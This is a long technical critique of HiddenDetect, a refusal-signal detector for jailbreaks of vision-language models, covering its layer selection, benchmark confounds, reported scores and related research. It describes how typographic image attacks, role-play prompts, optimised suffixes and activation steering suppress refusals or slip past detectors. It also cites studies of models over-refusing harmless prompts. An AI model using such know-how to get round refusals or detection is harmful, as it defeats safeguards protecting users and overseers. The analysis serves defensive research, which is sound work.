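The first version of the paper labels these figures AUPRC, and a later version labels them AUROC. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which tracks what share of the flagged queries are really malicious as the detector catches more of the malicious ones. The two measures usually give different numbers, so one of the labels is presumably wrong. This doesn't change the reading of the table much, because a figure near 0.5 is close to guessing on either measure. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of malicious queries in the test, and Jiang and colleagues sampled their image sets to be roughly balanced.

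On every set, using only the selected layers works better than using all layers. The gain is 0.190 on FigImg, 0.064 on FigTxt and only 0.017 on MM-SafetyBench. On FigImg, the layers outside the selected range do no better than chance, and including them makes detection much worse.

The FigTxt column needs some caution because a score that only reflects whether a query has an image could do well on it without detecting malice. All three sets in this test use MM-Vet for the harmless queries, and every MM-Vet question comes with an image, but FigTxt queries have none.

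The ablation's other two columns also conflict with the main results for LLaVA. The ablation gives 0.830 on FigImg and 0.977 on MM-SafetyBench, while the main results are nearly the reverse, at 0.997 and 0.846. The ablation uses a plain sum instead of the trapezoidal rule, which Jiang and colleagues say has a negligible effect. The trapezoidal rule only halves the weight of two of the 14 layers, so it could hardly cause such a large difference. The most likely explanation seems to be that the main table's two column labels are swapped, since the figures would then agree to within 0.02. In that case, FigImg is the harder of the two sets for the detector.

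In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues tested whether the selected layers influence refusals. They multiplied the weights of those layers by 1.1 or 1.2 and counted how many harmless queries containing alarming words the model refused. Each query came with a harmless image. The unmodified model refused 33 of the queries.

| Multiplier | Layers 16–22 | Layers 23–29 | Layers 16–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
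| 1.1 | 40 | 43 | 47 |
| 1.2 | 39 | 44 | 49 |

Strengthening these layers makes the model refuse more, but the experiment has no control. Without the same counts for layers 0 to 15, we can't tell whether the selected layers are special or whether amplifying any 14 layers would have a similar effect. The queries were also harmless, so the additional refusals were mistaken.

Neither experiment tests neighbouring ranges, such as 18 to 27, or repeats the selection with other example queries. The results support leaving out some layers in LLaVA, but they provide little evidence about whether the rule finds the best layers.

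### How easily the range can move

The rule keeps every layer from the first that beats the baseline to the last, so a single layer that beats it by chance can widen the range considerably. If layer 4 of LLaVA had scored slightly above the baseline, the range would have been 4 to 29, adding 12 layers. Chance can also shorten the range if a layer at either end falls below the baseline. Layers in the middle are kept whether or not they beat it.

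Such accidents are plausible with six queries per group. If the layer scores within a group have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the discrepancy is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{6} + \frac{1}{6}} \approx 0.58\,\sigma$$

With $\sigma = 0.02$ this is about 0.012, as large as the baseline in the six-layer example. The actual error in the comparison is probably smaller, because the same twelve queries determine both the baseline and the discrepancy, so some of the error cancels. It should cancel least for early layers, whose states have the least in common with the last layer's, and these layers do the most damage when included by mistake.

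If the code reads only the last layer's state after normalisation, as can happen with the Transformers library, that will shift the baseline too.

The rule also uses only the difference between average scores, not how much the scores vary. Suppose one layer has a discrepancy of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while another has a discrepancy of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.002. The groups are 0.6 standard deviations apart in the first layer, where they overlap heavily, and five standard deviations apart in the second, where they hardly overlap. Yet with a baseline of 0.012, the first layer passes and the second fails. Dividing each discrepancy by the standard deviation would fix this in principle, though six queries give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

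The rule can apparently also end in a very short range. Liang and colleagues, who tested HiddenDetect on three models, used layers 16 to 29 for LLaVA but only layer 24 for Qwen2.5-VL and only layer 26 for CogVLM. The trapezoidal rule fails here, because a single point has no area under it:

$$D = F_{26} - \frac{F_{26} + F_{26}}{2} = 0$$

Every query would get the same score, so the AUROC would be exactly 0.5. Their results for both models differ from 0.5, so they must have scored the queries some other way, most likely with the layer score itself, though they do not say. A two-layer range would work, but the score would be the average of the two layers' scores.

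### Every layer counts the same

Apart from the two end layers, the sum gives every layer the same weight. Adding up scores is a sensible way to reduce noise when the noise in each score is independent. The average of 14 independent scores has a standard deviation of only $0.27\,\sigma$. But each hidden state is the previous one plus an update, so the scores of nearby layers tend to rise and fall together. If every pair of scores has a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average of $n$ scores is

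$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

With $n = 14$ and an illustrative correlation of 0.9, that is $0.95\,\sigma$, barely better than one layer alone. This may be part of why a single layer was enough for CogVLM. Averaged over five attacks, Liang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.94 for CogVLM, compared with 0.87 for LLaVA with 14 layers, but only 0.68 for Qwen2.5-VL, which also used one layer. The models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the range, but CogVLM's result shows that a wide range isn't necessary for good detection.

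Another reason to use several layers is that the refusal signal may peak in different places for different attacks. A sum will catch the peak wherever it falls in the range, but low values elsewhere can cancel it. Go back to the six-layer example with its threshold of 0.100 and compare two queries:

| Query | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Detection score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
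| One strong peak | −0.015 | −0.010 | 0.110 | −0.005 | 0.090 | no |
| Slightly raised throughout | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.105 | yes |

One of the first query's layer scores is far above any of the second's, and above the unsafe average at that layer, but the detector lets the query through. The second query could be a harmless question about criminal law that makes crime words slightly more likely at every layer. A peak in an end layer would add even less to the combined score, because end layers get half weight.

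*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, a study of language models, provides some evidence that refusal is patchy. It found a sparse pattern that changes across intermediate layers and across important tokens in the query. Summing layer scores at the last position would include layers that carry little signal and miss the other tokens. Taking the maximum layer score instead would catch a signal that is strong in only one layer, but a single noisy layer could also trigger a false alarm. Liang and colleagues criticize the comparison of raw states by cosine similarity more generally, because it treats features as independent and equally important.

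Other detectors select layers individually. *SALLIE* (2026) describes one, Representational Contrastive Scoring, which measures distances at each selected layer after a learned projection. The obvious next step is to learn weights for the layers, but this requires more labelled examples.

### The twelve example queries and the test sets

Jiang and colleagues print all twelve example queries but don't say where they come from. Several closely resemble the data they later test on.

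| Example queries | What they contain | Most similar test data |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 and 2 | An image with a written phrase about hacking or illegal gambling, and a text asking for the steps of "this activity" | MM-SafetyBench |
| Unsafe 3 | An image of a magazine, and a request for a pornographic story for it | Possibly MM-SafetyBench |
| Unsafe 4 | An image of a written heading about illegal surveillance with an empty numbered list, and a text asking the model to fill it in | FigImg |
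| Unsafe 5 | Text that pressures the model to explain how to manipulate medical records | None of the sets in the ablation |
| Unsafe 6 | Text that makes the model play a chatbot without rules, then asks about ethnic cleansing | None of the sets in the ablation |
| Safe 1 to 4 | Images with questions about an equation, a fruit, a painting and an animal | MM-Vet |
| Safe 5 and 6 | Text about a birthday cake and a bunny | None of the sets in the ablation |

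The examples resemble the test items in format, though the safe image questions do so less closely because MM-Vet covers many kinds of ordinary visual question. Some of the examples may be actual test items, which anyone could check by searching the released test files for the twelve short texts. Even if all four safe image questions came from MM-Vet, they would be under 2% of its 218 questions, so scoring them again in the test would barely affect the results.

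More importantly, the detector could have learned very little from the examples, because they only determine where the range of layers starts and ends. In a 32-layer model, the range can start and end anywhere from layer 0 to layer 30, which allows $31 \times 32 / 2 = 496$ ranges. Choosing one of them takes about nine bits of information, whereas a linear classifier on a hidden state with 4,096 entries would fit 4,097 numbers. Nine bits are too few for HiddenDetect to memorise the look of a FigStep image, so "training-free" is a fair description in this sense.

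The examples could still bias the range towards layers that work best for their formats. The ablation evidence is mixed. Selecting layers helped most on FigImg, whose format is among the examples, but least on MM-SafetyBench, whose format appears at least twice. Dropping unsafe example 4, choosing the range again and rerunning FigImg would test this directly, as would doing the same with examples 1 to 3 and MM-SafetyBench.

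The rule needs the labels on the twelve queries, although Jiang and colleagues write that the method generalises to unseen adversarial prompts "without requiring labeled training data", which is a stronger claim than "training-free". FigStep and MM-SafetyBench are also not unseen kinds of attack, so good results on them don't show how the detector handles a format that nobody thought to include. Tests on other attacks are more informative about that.

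The safe and unsafe queries also differ in layout and length. Jiang and colleagues mixed text, images with writing and ordinary images so that no one format would bias the choice of layers. But none of the safe queries asks the model to fill in an empty list or carry out an activity named in the image. The last unsafe query is a long role-play script, while each safe text query is a single sentence. Some of the discrepancy at a layer may therefore reflect these differences rather than safety. Pairing each unsafe example with a harmless one in the same template, such as an image headed "Methods to bake bread" above an empty list, would remove most of them. Jiang and colleagues do something similar in their FigTxt test, where half of the harmless questions copy FigStep's step-by-step wording.

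## Why would a query that gets past refusal still carry a refusal signal?

HiddenDetect can catch a successful jailbreak only if the model's middle layers carry a refusal signal even though the model goes on to answer. This is possible because one layer can raise the score of "sorry" and a later layer can lower it before the model produces its first word. But the middle layers might instead represent a request as harmful without moving towards refusal, and a refusal score could then miss it.

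### The delayed signal

Jiang and colleagues compared direct harmful requests with disguised ones, with and without a generated image, and plotted the layer score $F_\ell$ for each kind. The direct requests scored higher at every layer. The disguised ones scored low in the early and middle layers and peaked later, and those with a generated image peaked latest. They also report that attacks succeed more often when the peak comes later. They argue that the model reacts to the harm later because it first has to merge the image with the text and work out the plain request behind the disguise.

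All of this evidence is correlational, and Jiang and colleagues call the link between late peaks and successful attacks strong without giving a coefficient. If the link is based on only these four kinds of query, even a perfect match in order would occur by chance one time in 24. The delay could also come from how the model processes images and have little to do with safety. Image content takes several layers to reach the last position whether it is harmful or not, so a photograph of a dog may make "dog" readable later than the typed word does.

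The finding is also a problem for the detector, because the most effective attacks leave the weakest refusal signal. The detector can still work as long as harmless queries score even lower. On LLaVA, FigStep queries were mixed with harmless ones in the early layers, began to separate by layer 10, and stood out most at layers 22 to 24. In the last layer, many malicious queries scored below harmless ones, which would make sense if the model was already set to answer by then.

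Jiang and colleagues found that the gap between the average scores of unsafe and safe examples shrinks near the output, but it's not clear that the signal itself fades there. The disguised queries' own scores peak late, so the gap may shrink partly because the scores of harmless queries rise.

The weight-scaling test was the only intervention, and amplifying layers 16 to 29 made the model refuse more harmless queries. This shows that these layers affect refusals, but it doesn't isolate the refusal signal, because scaling the weights amplifies everything the layers do. A more relevant test would add only the refusal-word direction to the middle layers while the model processes jailbreaks that worked. If those queries carry a suppressed refusal, the model should then refuse some of them.

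### Recognising harm without moving to refuse

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues examined text-only chat models at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template tokens that close the user's turn. They chose these positions because the models refused far fewer harmful instructions when the prompt omitted those template tokens.

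They formed one cluster from harmful instructions that the model refused and another from harmless instructions that it answered. Then they checked where the model's mistakes fell:

| Instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

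At the end of the instruction, the model's hidden states group by whether the query is harmful, but a few tokens later they group by whether the model is about to refuse. HiddenDetect uses the hidden states from the later position, where a harmful query that the model will answer looks more like a harmless one.

To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each prompt asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". Adding the refusal direction also produced "No" for a request to make a bomb, even though that answer would mean the request is safe. The refusal direction therefore seems to push the model towards words of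 refusal regardless of what they mean in context. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

Zhao and colleagues also found that jailbreaks generally lowered the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them. This supports the idea that a model can recognise harm and still comply. However, the signal that stayed high was harmfulness rather than refusal, and they measured it at a position that HiddenDetect does not use.

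HiddenDetect's score might still reflect some of the harmfulness of a query that gets past refusal, because its word list includes words about danger as well as apologies. The last token position also seems to retain some information about harm. *SafeDepth* (2026) trained a linear classifier on the last input token's state at each layer. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 were already classified as dangerous at layer 20, but the model still gave harmful answers to them. However, a classifier trained on labelled prompts can detect information that a fixed word list misses.

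The two signals may also overlap more in some layers than in others. *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B were most similar around layer 12 and diverged most in layers 20 to 28. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) found that the average projection of harmful prompts onto a harm direction rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32, while harmless prompts stayed near zero. The gap Jiang and colleagues measured, however, shrinks near the final layer. These results suggest that recognition of harm persists while the tendency to refuse weakens, but they come from different models and different vectors, so the comparison is loose.

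### Successful jailbreaks look different from refusals

An image attack might stop the model from recognising the harm, or the model might recognise it and still fail to refuse. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, argue for the second explanation. They point out that earlier support for the first came from queries whose text had been reworded to be harmless, leaving the harm only in the image. The rewording could itself cause the failure, or the image might not convey the harm, since a concept such as fraud is hard to show in a picture. They therefore kept the text openly harmful and added images.

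They compared 7,290 such queries with 3,000 harmless ones in three vision-language models, again using the last position. Harmless queries, refused harmful queries and successful jailbreaks formed three groups. In a two-dimensional projection of LLaVA-1.5-7B's layer 19, one axis separated harmless queries from harmful ones, and the other separated refused queries from successful jailbreaks. Simple classifiers distinguished the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers.

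This supports half of HiddenDetect's assumption, because successful jailbreaks do differ from harmless queries before the reply starts. But by layer 19, which is well inside the range HiddenDetect uses for LLaVA-1.6, they also differ from refused queries. If a jailbreak were a normal refusal that only the last few layers cancelled, jailbreaks and refused queries should still look alike at that layer.

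Wei and colleagues then intervened. They defined a jailbreak direction, which runs from the average refused query to the average successful jailbreak, and measured how far adding the image moves a query along it:

$$s^\ell = (h^\ell_{\text{with image}} - h^\ell_{\text{text only}}) \cdot d^\ell$$

Here $d^\ell$ is the jailbreak direction at layer $\ell$, scaled to length 1. When a hidden state had moved far enough along this direction, the defense subtracted its component in that direction. On HADES, a set of harmful requests with images, this cut the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 84.9% to 12.4% for images that combined a picture with writing. Pushing refused queries along the direction turned 67.7% to 80.1% of them into jailbreaks. These results show that the direction affects whether the model refuses, which the separation alone could not show.

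The evidence that the model recognises the harm is weaker. The harmless queries came from an ordinary visual-instruction dataset, while the harmful ones came from safety benchmarks with generated pictures and written phrases, so differences in style may account for some of the separation. Wei and colleagues also note that many jailbroken answers contain safety warnings, such as one that gives steps for hacking a device and ends with a reminder that hacking is illegal. But their list of warning phrases includes "please note that" and "it is important to note", which are common in harmless answers too. The list also includes "illegal" and "harmful", which are both on HiddenDetect's word list. If a model prepares such a warning before it starts to answer, HiddenDetect may be detecting the warning rather than a refusal.

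In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) show more cleanly that refusal can change even when the model's processing of the request does not. In most of their tests, they placed a white image after the request, where it can't affect how the model processes the request's own tokens. Yet MiMo-VL-7B, with its reasoning mode off, refused 93.9% of harmful requests as text alone and 69.6% with the white image. The states at the request were the same in both cases, so the image must have affected a later step. However, these requests were openly harmful. FigStep puts the request inside the image, so the model has to read the image before it can recognise any harm, and it may fail to do that.

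### Where in the query the signal is strongest

HiddenDetect uses only the hidden state at the last position, which may not be the best place to detect refusal. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues ran text-only models on pairs of prompts such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?". They copied hidden states from the harmful run into the harmless one, a few layers at a time, and checked whether the model then refused the harmless prompt.

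Copying the state at the harmful word had a strong effect from the early layers on, because that state contains the word. Copying the state at the next token had little effect in the early layers but a very strong one in the middle layers. Hu and colleagues take this as the point where the model builds the refusal. The effect then weakened and partly recovered at the last token. With 160 prompt pairs in Llama-3.2-3B, copying three layers at the token after the harmful word caused refusals in over 60% of cases at best, compared with about 30% at the last token.

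These percentages measure how much a state can affect the reply, not how much a detector can read from it. A change just after the harmful word can influence every later position, while one at the last token mostly affects how the reply begins. As the model continues, it still attends to an unchanged question about cake. In some cases, it began with "I'm" but went on to "happy" instead of "sorry". The last token may therefore hold more information about the harm than the 30% figure would indicate.

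Still, attacks seem to affect the last position more than earlier ones. A suffix added after a harmful request cannot change the model's states at the request, but it can change the states that come after. Hu and colleagues built a detector from an averaged refusal direction at the last token, and it caught almost none of the attacks that used optimised suffixes.

This protection may not carry over to images. LLaVA places the image before the text, so an optimised image can influence every text position, including the one just after a harmful word. With FigStep, the harmful words are inside the image, and it is unclear which position counts as "just after" them. Repeating the copying experiment on a vision-language model would help clarify both cases.

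### Can a model compute a refusal and then override it?

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested whether later layers can block a refusal. They extracted a direction for a compliant persona by comparing two sets of prompts, one telling the model to be compliant and the other telling it the opposite. Adding this direction at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, cut refusals of 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. The modified model complied with only 42.2% of the prompts and produced incoherent or otherwise degenerate text for 56.2%.

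The persona and refusal directions had a cosine of −0.18, where exact opposites would have −1, so the persona doesn't work just by cancelling the refusal direction. Removing the persona component at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8%. Zhong and Li conclude from this that the model computes the refusal earlier and the persona blocks its expression in late layers.

Removing the persona component at layer 20 mostly undoes what Zhong and Li have just added there, so the result at layer 22 is more informative. Removing the component at layer 22 restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 barely raised refusals, to 2.6%, but adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised them to 65.5%. This also fits a block in the late layers, but Zhong and Li inserted the block at layer 20, so it would naturally act after layer 14.

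A model can compute a refusal and then fail to express it. Zhong and Li edited the hidden states directly rather than using role-play prompts, so their experiment did not test whether ordinary jailbreaks cause this. If a role-play prompt did work this way, layers before the point where the refusal is blocked would still carry the refusal signal, and a sum over many layers would retain some of it.

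### What a refusal score misses and what it wrongly flags

Suppose that a detector's score is a mixture of how harmful the model takes a query to be, $h$, and how inclined the model is to refuse, $r$:

$$S = w\,h + (1 - w)\,r$$

The weight $w$ runs from 0 for a pure refusal score to 1 for a pure harmfulness score. If $h$ and $r$ are each either 0 or 1, the four kinds of query score as follows:

| Query | $h$ | $r$ | Score at $w = 0$ | Score at $w = 0.5$ | Score at $w = 0.8$ |
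|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, answered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, refused | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Successful jailbreak | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Harmless, refused | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A pure refusal score gives successful jailbreaks the same score as ordinary harmless queries. It flags only the harmful queries the model would refuse anyway and the harmless ones it wrongly refuses. With equal weights, a jailbreak with no refusal signal gets the same score as a wrongly refused query, so no threshold can separate them. A small leftover refusal signal can break this tie. If the jailbreak has $r = 0.3$, it scores above the wrongly refused query whenever the weight $w$ is greater than about 0.41.

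HiddenDetect's $w$ depends on which words made the list and how the model uses them, and nobody chose it deliberately. Scoring the words about harm and the words of apology separately would be a simple improvement. A high harm score with a low apology score would then suggest a possible jailbreak, and the method would still need no training. Zhao and colleagues build a detector from the harmfulness clusters alone. On Qwen2, it identified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content.

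The last row of the table is a problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, trained classifiers to separate malicious prompts from ordinary harmless ones in three text-only models. They then ran the classifiers on 100 harmless prompts of a kind models tend to refuse, and the classifiers mostly labeled them malicious. The hidden states of these prompts also had higher cosine similarity to those of malicious prompts than the hidden states of ordinary harmless prompts did.

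Zhang, Chen and colleagues also applied vocabulary projection to Llama-3-8B, as HiddenDetect does to its models. Malicious prompts produced words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and ordinary harmless ones produced "sure" and "glad". The harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals produced words of both kinds, including "unfortunately" and "sure". "Unfortunately" is on HiddenDetect's list, so a prompt like this could raise the score even if the model answers it.

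How often this matters depends a lot on the model. On a set of deliberately difficult harmless prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 65.2% and Mistral-7B only 14.5%. Mistral may therefore answer many of the 100 prompts. If a flag only leads to a refusal, flagging a query that the model would have refused anyway makes little difference to the user. The false alarms that matter are harmless queries that the model comes close to refusing but would have answered.

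Two other text-only studies found less overlap between refusals of harmful and harmless prompts. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), wrongly refused prompts fell among the answered prompts along an averaged refusal direction, far from refused harmful ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared other directions with a reference direction for refusals of harmful prompts. The average cosine with the reference was 0.70 for a direction that captured the same contrast in other data, and 0.39 for a direction for refusals of harmless prompts. The two kinds of refusal are therefore related but distinct, so a direction computed from refused harmful prompts may produce fewer false alarms than a list of refusal words.

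For vision-language models, simply including an image can also change the score. In 17 of the 22 model settings that Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested, a blank image clearly changed how readily the model refused. In the 14 settings where refusals of both harmless and harmful requests clearly changed, both rose or both fell. With the blank image, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 74.1% of harmless requests, up from 40.0%. Refusals rose in one version of LLaVA-1.5-7B and fell in another with different safety training. In three of five models, the refusal signal at the last token shifted before the reply began. A threshold set on text queries may therefore cause many false alarms or miss more attacks when queries include images, depending on the model.

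Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals on safety grounds. At every layer, the hidden states of the two kinds of refusal were less similar to each other than those of matched prompts that the models answered. This difference should help detectors that compare whole hidden states tell the two apart. It should help HiddenDetect less, because both kinds of refusal can begin with "Sorry" or "Unfortunately". A request to read the prices from a blurred photograph of a menu could raise HiddenDetect's score for that reason alone.

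## How well did the method do in its authors' own tests?

Jiang and colleagues tested HiddenDetect on three open vision-language models (LLaVA-1.6-7B, CogVLM-chat-v1.1 and Qwen-VL-Chat). It beat seven other detectors on every model and every test set. How to interpret its scores depends a lot on the harmless queries in each test.

### The four test sets

Two of the sets are text only, and the other two pair each text with an image:

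| Set | Malicious queries | Harmless queries |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest (text) | 200 unsafe prompts | 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones |
| FigTxt (text) | 350 FigStep requests on seven of its ten topics | 300 questions written for this test |
| FigImg (image and text) | FigStep images on all ten topics | MM-Vet |
| MM-SafetyBench (image and text) | Queries from eight of its 13 scenarios | MM-Vet |

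Röttger and colleagues (2024) designed XSTest to find models that refuse too readily. A typical safe prompt is a question about how to kill a Python process. Jiang and colleagues made FigTxt themselves. Half of its harmless questions are direct, and half copy the step-by-step style of FigStep's texts. MM-Vet tests ordinary skills such as recognising objects and reading text in pictures.

Jiang and colleagues used only eight of MM-SafetyBench's scenarios in their test. They mention this in the notes that accompany their code but not in the paper, and they don't name the eight. The benchmark's scenarios on legal, financial and health advice contain mostly harmless requests, so if the eight include these, a near-perfect score would be hard to explain as detection of harm. If they don't, the test is fairer, but the score doesn't show how the method would do on the rest of the benchmark.

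The code also prepares two test sets that don't appear in the paper's results. One comes from JailBreakV-28K, a large collection of jailbreaks, and the other pairs each prompt in a list of harmful requests with four images altered by optimisation. The published scores therefore don't cover such images.

### The scores

Here are the average AUROCs over the four sets for HiddenDetect and four of its rivals:

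| Detector | LLaVA | CogVLM | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 0.922 | 0.903 | 0.826 |
| GradSafe | 0.798 | 0.776 | 0.721 |
| GPT-4V as judge | 0.752 | 0.727 | 0.674 |
| Self-detection | 0.734 | 0.709 | 0.654 |
| Perplexity | 0.719 | 0.692 | 0.638 |

GradSafe, which uses the model's gradients, came second on all three models. The other three detectors in the comparison, MirrorCheck, CIDER and JailGuard, did about as well as GPT-4V.

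HiddenDetect's scores on the individual sets vary more than its averages. This table uses the column labels from the published version of the paper:

| Model | XSTest | FigTxt | MM-SafetyBench | FigImg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 |

### Problems in the reported figures

The last two column labels differ between versions of the paper. The first version, from February 2025, gives 0.997 for FigImg and 0.846 for MM-SafetyBench. The version that Jiang and colleagues published in July 2025 swaps the labels but leaves every detector's scores unchanged. The later labels are almost certainly right, because they agree with the layer ablation. The swap doesn't affect the averages, but readers of the first version will think that HiddenDetect handles FigStep images almost perfectly,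 when they are one of its weaker points.

The comparison with other detectors has problems too. The main table marks perplexity, self-detection and GPT-4V as requiring training, but self-detection and GPT-4V only prompt an existing model, and perplexity needs no training unless a trained classifier is added. In the text, Jiang and colleagues also report averages of 0.791, 0.769 and 0.716 for another detector, Gradient Cuff, which would put it just behind GradSafe, but the table omits it.

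GPT-4V scores 0.649 on XSTest when the protected model is LLaVA, 0.623 when it is CogVLM and 0.567 when it is Qwen-VL. GPT-4V is a separate commercial model, so its score should be the same for all three if it judged only the queries. It may have judged the models' answers, but the paper doesn't describe its task.

The seven rival detectors' scores are also surprisingly regular. On all three models, each detector scores lowest on XSTest, followed by FigImg, FigTxt and MM-SafetyBench. Some sets are probably easier than others for almost any detector, but these detectors work in very different ways, so one might expect at least a few exceptions. An independent rerun of the rival detectors would be useful before anyone relies on the size of HiddenDetect's lead.

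### Detecting harm or recognising the dataset?

In both image tests, all the malicious queries come from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another. The harmless dataset, MM-Vet, contains questions about ordinary pictures, whereas many of the malicious queries pair an image of a written phrase with a request to list steps. A detector can therefore do well on these tests by responding to the format rather than the harm.

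FigImg is the extreme case because every malicious query uses FigStep's standard text, which asks the model to fill in an empty list. A rule that flags this text would get an AUROC of 1 without looking at the image. For a rule like this, which only says yes or no, the AUROC depends on its detection rate and false-positive rate:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + \text{detection rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}{2}$$

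If 95% of the malicious queries in another test asked for a list of steps, and 3% of the harmless ones did, flagging every request for steps would give an AUROC of 0.96. That is higher than HiddenDetect's average on any of the three models.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this kind of shortcut can matter. He collected 105,000 text prompts from 18 datasets, most of which were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, and trained classifiers on the hidden states that four models produced for them. One classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. On Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier for malicious prompts reached an AUROC of 0.996 when its test prompts came from the same datasets as its training prompts. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset in turn out of training and tested on it. Across the four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 percentage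 points.

HiddenDetect is less exposed to this problem than a trained classifier because it can hardly learn what a dataset looks like. The format of a prompt can still affect its score by accident. For example, a list with empty items may make the model more likely to produce "Sorry" or "Unfortunately" because there is nothing to read, and both are on HiddenDetect's list of refusal words. The choice of layers could add to this effect, since the examples used to choose the layers included the same formats.

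The scores give some clues about how much HiddenDetect responds to a query's format rather than its harmfulness. It scores 0.846 on FigImg with LLaVA, where a detector that only recognised the template would score 1. So it either uses something other than the template or recognises the template poorly. Its score of 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench is harder to interpret, because a very good detector of harm and a very good detector of the format would both score that high.

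FigTxt provides better evidence because half of its harmless questions copy FigStep's style. With two halves of equal size, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs against each half. Even if HiddenDetect separated the malicious requests perfectly from the direct questions, its AUROC against the other half on LLaVA would have to be at least

$$2 \times 0.976 - 1 = 0.952$$

The same calculation gives at least 0.924 for CogVLM and 0.732 for Qwen-VL. A detector that responded only to the step-by-step style would do no better than 0.5 on that half. So on LLaVA and CogVLM, at least, HiddenDetect responds to more than the style of the request. But the subject of a harmful FigTxt request is explicit, so the detector may be responding only to words about crime or danger.

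A mismatch in format can also lower a score. In the layer ablation, Jiang and colleagues paired the FigTxt attacks with MM-Vet instead of the handwritten questions, and the AUROC on LLaVA was 0.925 instead of 0.976. The ablation also added up the layer scores slightly differently, which they say makes a negligible difference. The image scores therefore mix the effect of harm with the effect of format, but they aren't necessarily too high.

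Separating the two would require harmless queries that use the same templates as the malicious ones. The overview diagram in the published paper shows roughly such a pair. The malicious query asks for the steps to perform the activity in an image, and the harmless one asks how to learn the activity in an image. But the paper doesn't report a test on a set of such pairs.

### XSTest is the fairer test

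The most informative figures in the paper seem to be those for XSTest, which comes closest to a matched comparison because its safe prompts share alarming words with its unsafe ones. A detector that relies only on such words should do badly, but HiddenDetect scores 0.868 on LLaVA, 0.834 on CogVLM and 0.762 on Qwen-VL.

They are also where HiddenDetect's lead is clearest. It beats GradSafe by about 0.15 AUROC on all three models, compared with 0.07 to 0.09 on FigImg. With 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, an AUROC of 0.868 has a standard error of about 0.018, so the choice of prompts alone is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

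The absolute level is less impressive. Jiang and colleagues report no detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate, but we can estimate them by assuming that the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow two normal distributions with the same spread. If $A$ is the AUROC and $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate, the detection rate is

$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big)$$

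where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This gives the following estimates for XSTest:

| Model | AUROC | Estimated detection rate at 5% false positives | Estimated detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.868 | 47% | 23% |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 39% | 17% |
| Qwen-VL | 0.762 | 26% | 9% |

The real rates could be higher or lower. *Beyond AUROC* made a similar comparison for another detector and found that the real rate was well below the normal estimate for several attacks. It also tested an adaptation of HiddenDetect on Vicuna-7B, a text-only model from the same family as the language model inside this version of LLaVA. The average AUROC was 0.930, close to the 0.922 on LLaVA, but the adaptation caught only 26.8% of attacks when the threshold was set for a target of 1% false positives.

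XSTest's safe prompts are deliberately written to sound dangerous. Most users rarely ask such questions, so a threshold that flags 5% of these prompts might flag a much smaller share of ordinary queries.

XSTest is the fairest of the four tests, but its main drawback is that it has no images, so it provides little evidence of how well HiddenDetect works on the queries it is meant for. The two image tests lack harmless queries that closely match the harmful ones.

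### A retest and the stated limitations

*JailDAM* (2025), which presents a rival detector, includes a retest of HiddenDetect on LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B. It again uses MM-Vet for the harmless queries, but the results are much lower:

| Malicious queries | Jiang and colleagues | *JailDAM* |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 0.997 | 0.827 |
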